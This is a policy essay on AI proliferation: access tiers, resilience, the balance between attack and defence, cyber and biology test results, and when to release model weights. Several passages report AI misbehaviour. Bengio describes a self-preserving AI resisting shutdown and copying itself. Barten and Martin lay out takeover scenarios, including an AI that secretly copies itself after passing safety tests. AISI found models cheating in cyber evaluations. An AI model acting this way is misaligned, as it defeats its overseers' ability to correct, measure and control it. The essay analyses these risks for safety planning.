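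The network would also have to coexist with today's companies. In the 2024 paper, Bengio suggested moving frontier development under a secure government umbrella, with companies selling safe products derived from it. Countries outside the network would have to join a treaty, but Bengio wrote at the time that there was no reliable way to verify compliance.

### Access by need and accountability

Toh and Jain would regulate who may use a model instead of how many organisations may develop one. Anyone could download models in their lowest tier, which are deliberately weak and meant for learning. Users of research and business models would face registration, identity checks and monitoring that grow stricter as capability rises. Only approved organisations could use frontier models, and only for approved purposes. Every use would be logged, and developers would not publish the weights.

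An assessor would judge each model on its capability, its autonomy, its intended field of use, and its purpose and safety record, then place it in the highest tier that any of these indicates. A moderately capable system that could acquire resources and create other agents might therefore count as a frontier model, and calling it educational would not lower its tier. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to make these decisions. Developers can classify their own models faster, but without an independent check.

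The main benefit is that a provider, unlike the publisher of an open model, can still correct its mistakes after release. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, so an open model's test results are a poor guide to how modified copies will behave. They acknowledge that tiers would not eliminate misuse. Tiers also would not prevent a developer's own failures, because the developer has the model before anyone classifies it.

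Several authorities could share responsibility for setting access rules. The writer Alex Chalmers, whom Belshaw quotes in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, would leave most decisions about use to professional bodies, universities and open-source communities that know the relevant field. States would handle the security of frontier weights and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Chalmers concedes that no number of such institutions would end the dominance of a few developers, but they would make developers answer to many authorities, which are harder to capture than one regulator.

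| Design | Gives more protection against | Leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| One base-model project, many sellers | A race to pre-train; the loss of one seller | Flaws in the base model; theft or seizure of the project |
| Several laboratories that share progress | One laboratory's failure; capture by one government | Shared faults; a leak from any member |
| Access tiers | Public misuse; mistakes that a provider can reverse | Developers' own failures; models from outside the system |

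Access tiers also become harder to maintain over time. If regulators fix the top tier's boundary at one level of capability, more developers will cross it as training gets cheaper, including some who ignore the rules. If they raise the boundary as the frontier advances, some models will drop into a lower tier while remaining just as dangerous.

### Preparing before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, builds a strategy around this problem in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. Toner observes that tasks needing a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Governments can realistically limit who builds the largest clusters, but terrorists only need a model good enough to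 help them make a pathogen or attack a power grid.

Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

Toner calls the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could help power and water companies strengthen their security, build the newest models' abilities into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. Toner, who is not a specialist in cybersecurity or biosecurity, offers these as illustrations.

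Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping frontier models private, which postpones its end, and Toner supports limited restrictions for that purpose. Researchers can also make it start earlier by predicting dangerous capabilities, as AI companies do when they test how much a model helps novices make biological weapons. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI help with known pathogens.

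If open models are four to nine months behind the frontier, as the 2026 estimates suggest, that lag may be too short for some preparations. A software company can repair a program in that time, but a country could hardly develop a universal flu vaccine or replace its hospitals' computers. Early warning would therefore be most valuable for biological defences, which take longest to build.

Toner, responding to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, agrees that a single AI-assisted attack could kill millions but disagrees with them about whether restriction can last. Toner has found that many other advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two so that defenders have time to adapt, which is close to Toner's own position.

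*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling who has AI becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. The paper proposes that societies also reduce the harm AI causes at any given level of access, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage.

### Spreading the defences

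The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and reject nonproliferation as a strategy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they treat AI as a powerful general-purpose technology whose effects will arrive slowly, because organisations need time to build products and change how they work. They expect people to remain in control, and they call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero.

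In their view, restricting access to AI creates single points of failure. If many applications rely on one model, an attacker who finds a weakness can exploit it in all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that depends on keeping AI scarce is also vulnerable if someone leaks a model or finds a cheaper way to train one. Controls on dangerous biological materials, by contrast, work whether or not an attacker uses AI.

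Narayanan and Kapoor expect most resilience measures to help whatever AI turns out to be. These include protecting the free press, building technical expertise in government, and setting up early-warning systems. They are less sure about open models, stronger competition, and having several regulators instead of one. These would spread power and make AI widely available for defence, but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would adopt them cautiously and be ready to change course, but changing course would come too late for any open models already published.

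Their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), adds a political objection. They estimate that restriction can delay wide access by a few months at most, so a government determined to keep dangerous AI scarce would have to keep tightening controls on models and research. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The example shows how a restriction can overreach, but the rollback also weakens their warning about permanent controls.

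The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose figures Gan used, disputes much of this view in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that people can safely rely on controlling an AI without aligning its goals with their own.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect an unreliable system to fail in less critical settings before anyone trusts it with important decisions. The evidence from July 2026 is mixed. Experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, so the testing itself caused the harm. But Hugging Face survived, and its staff used another developer's model to investigate the attack.

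### Resilience measures and the evidence for them

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) defines resilience as a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. The table gives some of the report's examples.

| Function | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | Screen DNA orders and the customers who place them | Find and patch weaknesses; require more than a password |
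| Absorb | Detect outbreaks early; trace contacts; quarantine | Isolate infected systems while backups run essential services |
| Recover | Distribute stockpiled vaccines, antibiotics and equipment | Restore data from offline copies |
| Adapt | Strengthen international biosecurity rules | Report incidents; reward better security |

Most of these measures are older than modern AI, and Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well they work against the dangers AI adds. Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are not. Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that looks for unknown software flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. This is encouraging, but a single success does not show how often it would work.

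Computer security provides a longer record. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that when worms began causing billions of dollars in damage, governments did not restrict access to computers. Software companies patched faster, improved their browsers and operating systems, and paid people who reported flaws. Anyone could download free automated tools that found flaws far faster than any human, yet people came to use them mainly for defense. The transition was painful, and for a time 15-year-olds could take down leading websites. Many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. This record is good evidence about repairable damage but weak evidence about attacks that kill people.

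Recovery also depends on systems that planners may have overlooked. Bengio and colleagues note that New York's airports resumed operations fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights were delayed because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail. Rehearsing recovery across several services at once could reveal such dependencies before an emergency.

Everyone benefits from resilience whether or not they pay for it, so nobody has enough reason to pay. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include AI resilience. Other commitments are much smaller, such as a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI and up to £4 million in grants from the UK AI Security Institute. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024 alone. Narayanan and Kapoor also blame politics, because resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, whereas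 a president can restrict a few companies by executive action.

Imperfect measures could make a large difference together. If four independent measures each stop half of the failures that reach them, together they stop 94 percent. Under the earlier formula, ten holders who each have a 1 percent yearly chance of failure carry a 26 percent risk of catastrophe over 30 years if society survives 90 percent of failures. A single such holder carries the same risk if society can survive no failures. If society could survive 99 percent of failures, the risk from ten holders would fall to 3 percent.

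The same preparations would also protect people from a lone holder's accidents, so they are worth making under any arrangement. If 90 percent of failures were survivable, one holder's 30-year risk would also be 3 percent. But vaccines and backups would do little against a holder that used its AI to seize power.

### How long the danger lasts

Bostrom points out that vulnerabilities can open and close. In his story of easily made nuclear weapons, the danger begins when someone discovers the method. It ends if people develop affordable protection against the explosions, or lose the technology needed to cause them. If neither happens, the world becomes "permanently vulnerable". Strong policing and global governance could still prevent a catastrophe, but they would have to last as long as the danger.

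The best arrangement therefore depends partly on whether defences will catch up. Suppose again that each holder has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, and that society can at first survive half of all failures. In one case, new defences raise that share to 99 percent after five years, while in the other it stays at half. The table shows the chance of catastrophe over 30 years.

| Who holds advanced AI | Defences improve after five years | Defences never improve |
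|---|---|---|
| Ten holders throughout | 24% | 78% |
| One holder for five years, then ten | 5% | 72% |
| One holder throughout | 3% | 14% |

If defences improve, concentrating AI in a single holder for five years achieves nearly all the reduction in risk, and another 25 years adds only two percentage points. If defences never improve, five years of concentration achieves little. The holder could then argue that giving up its position would be reckless, and its temporary control could become lasting.

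A single holder might refuse to give up control even after the danger had passed. If lasting rule by one holder counts as a catastrophe in itself, temporary concentration is worse than having ten holders throughout once the chance of refusal exceeds about 20 percent, even if defences improve. Concentration is therefore safer with a fixed end date and an outside authority strong enough to enforce it.

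Restrictions are also more likely to fail before a danger passes if the danger lasts a long time. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that a thief or a rival ends a monopoly, the monopoly has an 81 percent chance of lasting two years but only a 4 percent chance of lasting thirty. When the monopoly ended, a society that had relied on it and neglected its defences would be unprepared for many holders.

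Small yearly risks accumulate as well. A 0.1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe amounts to 3 percent over 30 years and 63 percent over a thousand. No constant risk is low enough to be safe forever, so the yearly risk has to keep falling. If it started at 1 percent and halved every ten years, the total risk would never exceed 14 percent. Resilience can produce such a decline if defences improve faster than new dangers appear.

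### Failures that nobody survives

Some failures may be impossible to prepare for. A pathogen might spread before anyone detected it and kill people faster than doctors could distribute a treatment. If even 2 percent of failures are like that, ten holders create a 6 percent risk of an unsurvivable failure over 30 years, however well society handles the rest, and a hundred holders create a 45 percent risk. Resilience lets society tolerate more holders of most capabilities, but the few capabilities that could cause an unsurvivable disaster still need to be restricted.

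A successful AI takeover would also be impossible to recover from, because the AI would prevent people from correcting the mistake. Toner explicitly excludes this danger from the argument for adaptation buffers. Societies have long experience of adapting to the misuse of powerful tools, but they have never faced machines more capable than themselves. In the 2024 paper, Bengio describes how an AI seeking to preserve itself might try to influence the people who want to turn it off. It might also copy itself across the internet, in which case shutting down one data centre would achieve little.

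The buffer might disappear even for misuse. Toner worries that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Several new threats could also arrive at once, along with economic and political turmoil, and overwhelm institutions that could have handled each separately.

Finally, defences may share a single point of failure. If the four measures that together stop 94 percent of failures all rely on one company's AI, and that AI is unavailable in a tenth of emergencies, the measures stop only 84 percent, which is below the 90 percent needed for ten holders to match one unchecked holder. The refusals that Hugging Face encountered and the suspension of Anthropic's models show two ways that defenders can lose a tool when they need it. Defenders can reduce this risk by keeping a second, separately trained model on their own machines and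 by maintaining defences that need no AI, such as offline backups and stocks of masks.

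## Whether advanced AI favours attack or defence

Spreading advanced AI gives it to both attackers and defenders, so the effect on safety depends on which of them it helps more. Suppose again that each holder has a 1 percent yearly chance of a failure that could become catastrophic. With one holder and a society that stops half of such failures, the risk of catastrophe is 0.5 percent a year. With ten holders, the risk would fall to 0.3 percent if they used AI to stop 97 percent of one another's failures, but it would rise to 7.7 percent if AI made attacks so easy that they could stop only 20 percent.

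### What the balance measures

Scholars of war have compared attack and defence since the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote about the "security dilemma" in 1978. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make its neighbours less safe. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, because states then have more to fear from one another and more reason to strike first.

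*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) says that Jervis suggested looking at both how much each side's spending achieves and how much a state gains by moving first. Most later scholars have looked only at spending. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome defences that cost $1 million, these scholars describe the balance as three to one.

A ratio of costs leaves out what each side stands to gain or lose. *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) therefore compares the value of an attack minus its cost with the value of the defence minus its cost. Slayton also denied that cyberspace has one balance for everyone. In a reply to reviewers at ISSF, a forum for research on international security, Slayton wrote that the advantage depends on how skilfully each opponent manages complex technology and how complex its goals are. The same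 attacker with the same AI model might fail against a bank with an expert security team and succeed against a small hospital without one.

Slayton's main case was Stuxnet, the US-Israeli computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plants in 2010. Slayton concluded that attackers lose some of their advantage when they target physical equipment instead of information networks. A reviewer at ISSF objected that Stuxnet was probably an outlier, but agreed that the article's most important lesson was about the skill of security professionals. If Slayton is right about skill, people given the same AI model will still not be equally protected.

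Tabarrok argued in 2023 that new technology rarely changes the balance between attack and defence by much, partly because the rate of deaths in conflict shows no long-run trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, a reply, objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. States may fight less often because their weapons have become more destructive.

*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* objects to plans, such as Buterin's, to speed up defensive technology. It argues that technologies have no fixed leaning towards attack or defence, and that defensive ones can be destabilising. Missile defences, for example, may make a state more willing to strike first because it expects to survive retaliation. But the post accepts that AI, and especially biotechnology, differ enough from older weapons to make some defensive acceleration very promising.

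### What happens when both sides improve

AI may strengthen attackers and defenders equally, and Garfinkel and Dafoe showed that this need not leave the balance unchanged. Their main example is the search for software flaws that the software's makers do not know about. An attacker can use such a flaw only if the defender has not already found and fixed it. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A at random and the defender finds D. The attacker can then expect to have

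A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws. The table shows the result for a system with ten flaws when both sides search equally hard.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When the attacker and defender each find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching by both gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once the defender finds most of the flaws, few are left for the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. It suggests that better tools for finding flaws could help attackers at first and defenders later.

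It also matters who gets a tool first. Suppose each side finds two flaws, leaving the attacker with an expected 1.6 it can use. If only the defender gets a better tool and finds eight, that number falls to 0.4. Once the attacker has the tool too, it returns to 1.6. In this model, a head start protects the defender permanently only if the defender uses it to find nearly all the flaws.

The same arithmetic can show the effect of giving more people the tool. Suppose equal numbers of attackers and defenders each find two of the ten flaws at random, and the defenders share what they find. With one on each side, attackers can use 1.6 flaws on average. That number rises to 2.5 with three on each side, then falls to 1.0 with ten and 0.1 with twenty. Giving the tool to a few more people could therefore be worse than either keeping it scarce or spreading it widely.

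That result depends on defenders fixing every flaw they find before anyone exploits it. When both sides find all ten flaws, the attacker can still use one if defenders fix only 90 percent in time, and five if they fix only half. If they fix only half, more searching by both sides never helps the defender. Slow repairs can turn a technology that should favour defence into one that favours attack.

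The model also assumes that nobody introduces new flaws, although programmers do so constantly, and that the flaws one side finds are independent of those the other finds. If AI tools tend to find the same flaws, defenders benefit because they are more likely to fix the ones attackers would have used. Similarity between AI systems would then be an advantage, even though it makes shared failures more likely.

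Defenders eventually gain the advantage only if they can cover every point of attack. France's Maginot Line of fortifications did not extend along the Belgian border, and Germany exploited this gap in 1940. Covering every point may be impossible against missiles. If defenders fire one interceptor at each missile, and each has a 90 percent chance of stopping its target, on average one missile gets through in an attack of ten and ten get through in an attack of a hundred. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could fire enough interceptors to block every path, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They left attacks with pathogens for later work.

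### When publishing research helps defenders

In 2019 OpenAI delayed publishing the largest versions of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed an argument from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether that argument applies to AI.

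They reasoned that publishing a discovery adds little to an attacker's power if the attacker would have made it anyway or cannot apply it. The people who gain the most are those who could use the discovery but could not have made it themselves. Publishing code helps less skilled attackers, while publishing a trained model's weights helps those who cannot afford to train one.

For defenders, publication is most useful when several conditions hold:

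- They did not already know about the danger and would not soon have discovered it.
- It prompts more people to look for a solution.
- An effective solution exists.
- People can adopt the solution quickly and cheaply.

Software often meets these conditions. A company can usually write a fix within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Physical systems are harder to change. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in lock systems where one master key opens every door, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped countries build nuclear weapons but not defend against them, because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

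AI often exploits ordinary human behaviour, which is harder still to change. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone. The fraud worked because people recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that habit. Software that detects AI-generated material may help, but attackers can use it to select whatever escapes detection. Grover's developers, whose model writes fake news, found that articles that had passed their detector were harder to catch afterwards.

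Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They did not weigh this against the other benefits of open science. They also wrote before AI models could find and repair software flaws on a large scale. Their conditions for publication to favour defence fit that use better than they fit fake news or imitated voices.

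### How the balance differs between fields

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) point out in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that the same AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. They expect that attackers will often have the easier task, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything.

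In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Barten and Martin (2025) estimated the balance between attack and defence separately for each field. They call their estimates speculative and wrote the analysis partly with AI.

| Field | Balance in 2025 | What AI might add for attackers | What AI might add for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours attack | Faster creation of new pathogens | Faster detection and treatments |
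| Cyber operations | Moderately favours attack | Automated discovery and use of flaws | Automated repair; software with mathematical proof that it works as specified |
| Mass persuasion | Unclear, perhaps favours attack | Propaganda on a large scale | Tools that check claims and detect manipulation |
| Persuasion of individuals | Depends on context | Arguments tailored to a person's weaknesses | AI advisers that warn of manipulation |
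| Physical attack | Depends on context | Better drones and new weapons | Surveillance, faster response and stronger buildings |

### Cyber operations

Before the latest models appeared, scholars leaned towards the view that cyberspace favours attackers but had not reached a consensus, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). Tests since then have shown that AI can do much more for an attacker than it could before.

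On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated technical fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

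GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both models devised and tested new techniques, which no model had done in AISI's earlier network simulations.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection software, but no security team, human or AI, responded to signs of an intrusion. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login credentials. AISI therefore learned much more about what the models could do inside a network than about whether they could get in. It plans to test starting positions both inside and outside the network in the next version.

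Other conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. The models had no human expert to guide them, and a larger budget or better supporting software might have improved their results. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The simulated network may also have been better protected than many real ones.

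Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or can evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own. He also expected open-weight models to reach similar ability during 2027, when attackers would no longer need to get past a developer's safeguards.

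In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports the model's results on challenges involving real software and hardware. Its success rate was 63 percent on easy challenges, up from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39 percent on hard ones, up from 17 percent. But neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

Defenders have made gains too. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that two UK government pilot schemes used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, such work eventually favours defence. But that result depends on the share of flaws that defenders find and fix, and a count of repairs does not show how many flaws remain.

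Defenders also have to avoid damaging the systems they protect. An attacker does not care whether an AI agent crashes a hospital's computers, but the hospital must test a change before making it. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, considers this mainly a matter of organisational politics. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, he warns that automated defence may struggle to keep up with AI-enabled attacks, and recommends automating the least risky tasks first. Many of these tasks involve advising a person instead of changing a system.

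Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, has suggested that organisations are much slower in practice. In Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*, he says AI lets attackers exploit, at great scale and speed, weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long, but has not created new kinds of attack.

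This problem would remain even if every organisation had access to the best model. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that AI could transform cyber defence, but only if governments, companies and nonprofits deliberately put it to use. Some repairs will take years however good the tools are. Replacing weak encryption across the internet, for example, requires changes to a vast number of separate systems. The flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 have made this task more urgent.

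### Biology

Biological attacks involve laboratory work, which is harder to automate than hacking. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested how much AI helped 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

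The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It is weaker evidence that they gave no help at all, because so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and the AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The results are also weak evidence about trained biologists, who might make better use of the advice, and about the much stronger models of late 2026.

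In December 2025, however, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. The announcement covered two years of AISI's work, and the department described the evaluations as controlled tests, not real-world use. Both findings can be true, since AI may help people with individual procedures without enabling them to complete a long sequence.

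The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* considers it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI in cyberspace. On biology, it notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The later trial does not show that this precaution was unnecessary.

Even if AI helped both sides equally with biological design, defenders would have more left to do. Health services must test a vaccine, manufacture it and give it to people one at a time. For some viruses, including HIV, decades of work have not produced an effective vaccine. An attacker also has practical work to do, but might need to succeed only once. Early detection and protective equipment reduce the defenders' disadvantage because they can work before anyone has developed a treatment.

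A low success rate among attackers is therefore less reassuring in biology than in cyber operations. If ten out of a thousand attempts to break into computers succeed, the victims can usually restore their systems. But a single contagious pathogen can spread widely, even if the other 999 attempts to make one fail.

### Could defensive AIs stop a takeover?

Barten and Martin asked whether AIs that reliably follow their operators' intentions could stop a hostile AI capable of taking over the world. The hostile AI might be misaligned, or its owner might want it to seize power. In one of their two takeover scenarios, the AI spends years making itself useful to companies and governments, then acts once it controls enough resources. In the other, a less capable AI attacks early, perhaps because it expects its developer to replace it.

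An early attack might fail and serve as a warning. In a slower scenario, people may already depend on the AI by the time they recognise the danger.

Defensive AIs would have advantages, including legal access to money and staff, public trust and cooperation from the authorities. But Barten and Martin argue that defensive AIs would have to obey the law, while a hostile AI could steal money, break into data centres and blackmail people. A private company's AI might be allowed to protect only its customers' computers. A police AI would have to wait for a crime and stay within its own country, and an army's AI might start a war by acting abroad.

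The law could also protect a dangerous AI for a time. Its owner might not believe it was a threat, or might want it to take over. If it gained power by persuasion and lawful business, there might be nobody with the authority to stop it in time. Governments could give defensive AIs wider powers, but people would then have to trust those AIs, and whoever controlled them, not to misuse those powers.

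Barten and Martin recommend several layers of defence, since one may catch what another misses. They illustrate this with an imaginary logistics AI that passes its safety tests and then secretly copies itself onto other companies' systems. Security software detects unusual traffic, a separate monitor detects unusual computing use, and people shut the AI down in time. The example shows how layered defence could work, but its outcome is invented, so it isn't evidence that the approach would succeed.

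Layers of defence help only if they cover every route to a takeover. Barten and Martin's "single domain theorem" holds that if attackers can win in any one field that is sufficient for a takeover, strong defences in other fields do not matter. The theorem is true almost by definition, but it matters in practice. If a hostile AI can try five independent routes and defenders have a 95 percent chance of blocking each one, the AI still has a 23 percent chance of getting through.

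That calculation may be too pessimistic, because people alerted by a failed attempt could shut the AI down before it tried again. It may also be too optimistic, because a single weakness could disable several defences at once. One reader, Seth Herd, argued that such defences might work against roughly human-level AI but not against one that can invent and plan far better than people. Herd expected them to provide months or years of safety. Barten and Martin conclude that the balance is uncertain, and that a world with many powerful AIs could face an existential threat even if developers learned to make AI do what its operators intend.

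To contain a hostile AI, other holders would therefore need the legal authority to act outside their own networks as well as equally capable systems.

### From test results to real attacks

A test can show that a model can carry out part of an attack. A real attacker must also obtain the model, get past any safeguards, enter the target and avoid being caught. Suppose attackers get into one network in five and then escape detection one time in four. Even if the model always succeeded at the remaining steps, only 5 percent of attacks would succeed.

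However, attackers do not need a high success rate if each attempt is cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs typically cost $168 each, so a thousand attempts would cost $168,000 in computing, and a 5 percent success rate would mean 50 compromised networks. But defenders could learn from the early attacks and block later ones, which separate test runs do not measure.

Test scores can also mislead because models can cheat. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that exploits a weakness in the test may pass without the skill the test is meant to measure. But cheating can itself require skill, so researchers have to read the records of each run before deciding what a success means.

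Most cyber tests measure attack but not defence. AISI acknowledged that its earlier simulations lacked active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alarms. The December test added defensive software but still had no one responding to attacks. To measure the balance between attack and defence, researchers would need to give capable AI to both sides, let the defenders prepare, and repeat the test across organisations with different levels of skill. They would also need to count the harm caused by defensive mistakes, such as shutting down a service that people needed.

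Reports of real attacks have the opposite weakness, because they include defenders but rarely isolate the effect of AI. AI-assisted attacks have recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, according to The Jakarta Post. These cases show that attackers are using AI. To judge whether AI has helped attackers more than defenders, investigators would also need to know how many attacks defenders stopped, how many would have succeeded without AI, and how quickly the victims recovered.

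## Whether restriction works, and whom it delays

Restricting AI to a few organizations protects people only until others get a comparable system, such as a rival's model, a stolen copy or an open release. A spy agency may get one long before a hospital does, in which case the restriction mainly delays the people who need protection.

### Who waits for a substitute

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this problem with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, copy its behaviour, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign equivalent. Opportunistic attackers cannot do any of these things, and act only if a capable model is easy to get. Distributed defenders are the many organisations and volunteer programmers who look after their own systems, often with little money.

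A developer that has just finished a dangerous model chooses among four policies:

- controlled access, in which the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model some time before the developer publishes it
- open weights with safeguards, which skilled users can remove
- open weights with few restrictions

Under controlled access, the sophisticated adversaries and the defenders look for substitutes, and how long they take is partly luck. Commey assumes that each group succeeds at a constant average rate, λ (lambda), however long it has already waited. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up. The chance that it has found one after t years is

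1 − e^(−λt)

Publishing the weights raises that chance to 1, so release adds e^(−λt). The faster a group finds substitutes, the less it gains from release.

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 13 and 17 months. The table shows the results if the model is equally useful to both.

| Time under restriction | Adversaries with a substitute | Defenders with a substitute | Release adds for adversaries | Release adds for defenders |
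|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21% | 16% | 79 points | 84 points |
| 1 year | 61% | 50% | 39 points | 50 points |
| 3 years | 94% | 88% | 6 points | 12 points |

Defenders gain more from release in every row because they are slower to find substitutes. Commey gets a similar result by adding up access over all future years, with less weight on later years. With a discount rate of ρ, a group under restriction has λ/(λ + ρ) of the access that immediate release would give it. At Commey's discount rate of 35 percent a year, this fraction is 73 percent for adversaries and 67 percent for defenders. Since the fraction rises with λ, restriction favours adversaries whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

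The result reverses if defenders are faster. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 82 points for adversaries after a year and only 22 for defenders. The result also depends on how useful the model is to each side. In Commey's baseline, the model is about 16 percent more useful to an adversary than to a defender. Under that assumption, release adds more to adversaries' capability over periods shorter than about seven months, and more to defenders' over longer periods.

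### Why release may still be worse

The comparison so far leaves out opportunistic attackers. They have almost no chance of finding a substitute, so release gives them nearly the whole benefit of the model, or 100 points on the scale in the table.

If a point of capability does as much good in defenders' hands as it does harm in sophisticated adversaries' hands, release is ahead by 11 points after a year. But opportunistic attackers' 100 points outweigh that lead if each point does more than about a ninth as much harm as one in sophisticated adversaries' hands. Release is also irreversible, because the developer cannot recall the weights.

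Safeguards on open weights can reduce opportunistic misuse even though experts can remove them. As a baseline, Commey assumes that they deter 62 percent of such misuse and make legitimate defensive work 13 percent less effective. Whether they are worthwhile depends on those two numbers, not on their failure to stop a spy agency.

At the baseline values, the best policy in the model is a defender-first window of about 21 months. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second, followed by controlled access and then release with few restrictions. Commey warns against reading the 21 months as a recommendation, since the model capped the window at two years.

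The best option depends on the values assumed. Release with few restrictions is best when opportunistic misuse is very low, release with safeguards when it is moderate, and the defender-first window when it is higher. Controlled access is best when misuse is severe and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes. If those adversaries find substitutes faster and nothing else changes, the case for release over controlled access always gets stronger, but controlled access may remain better however fast they find them.

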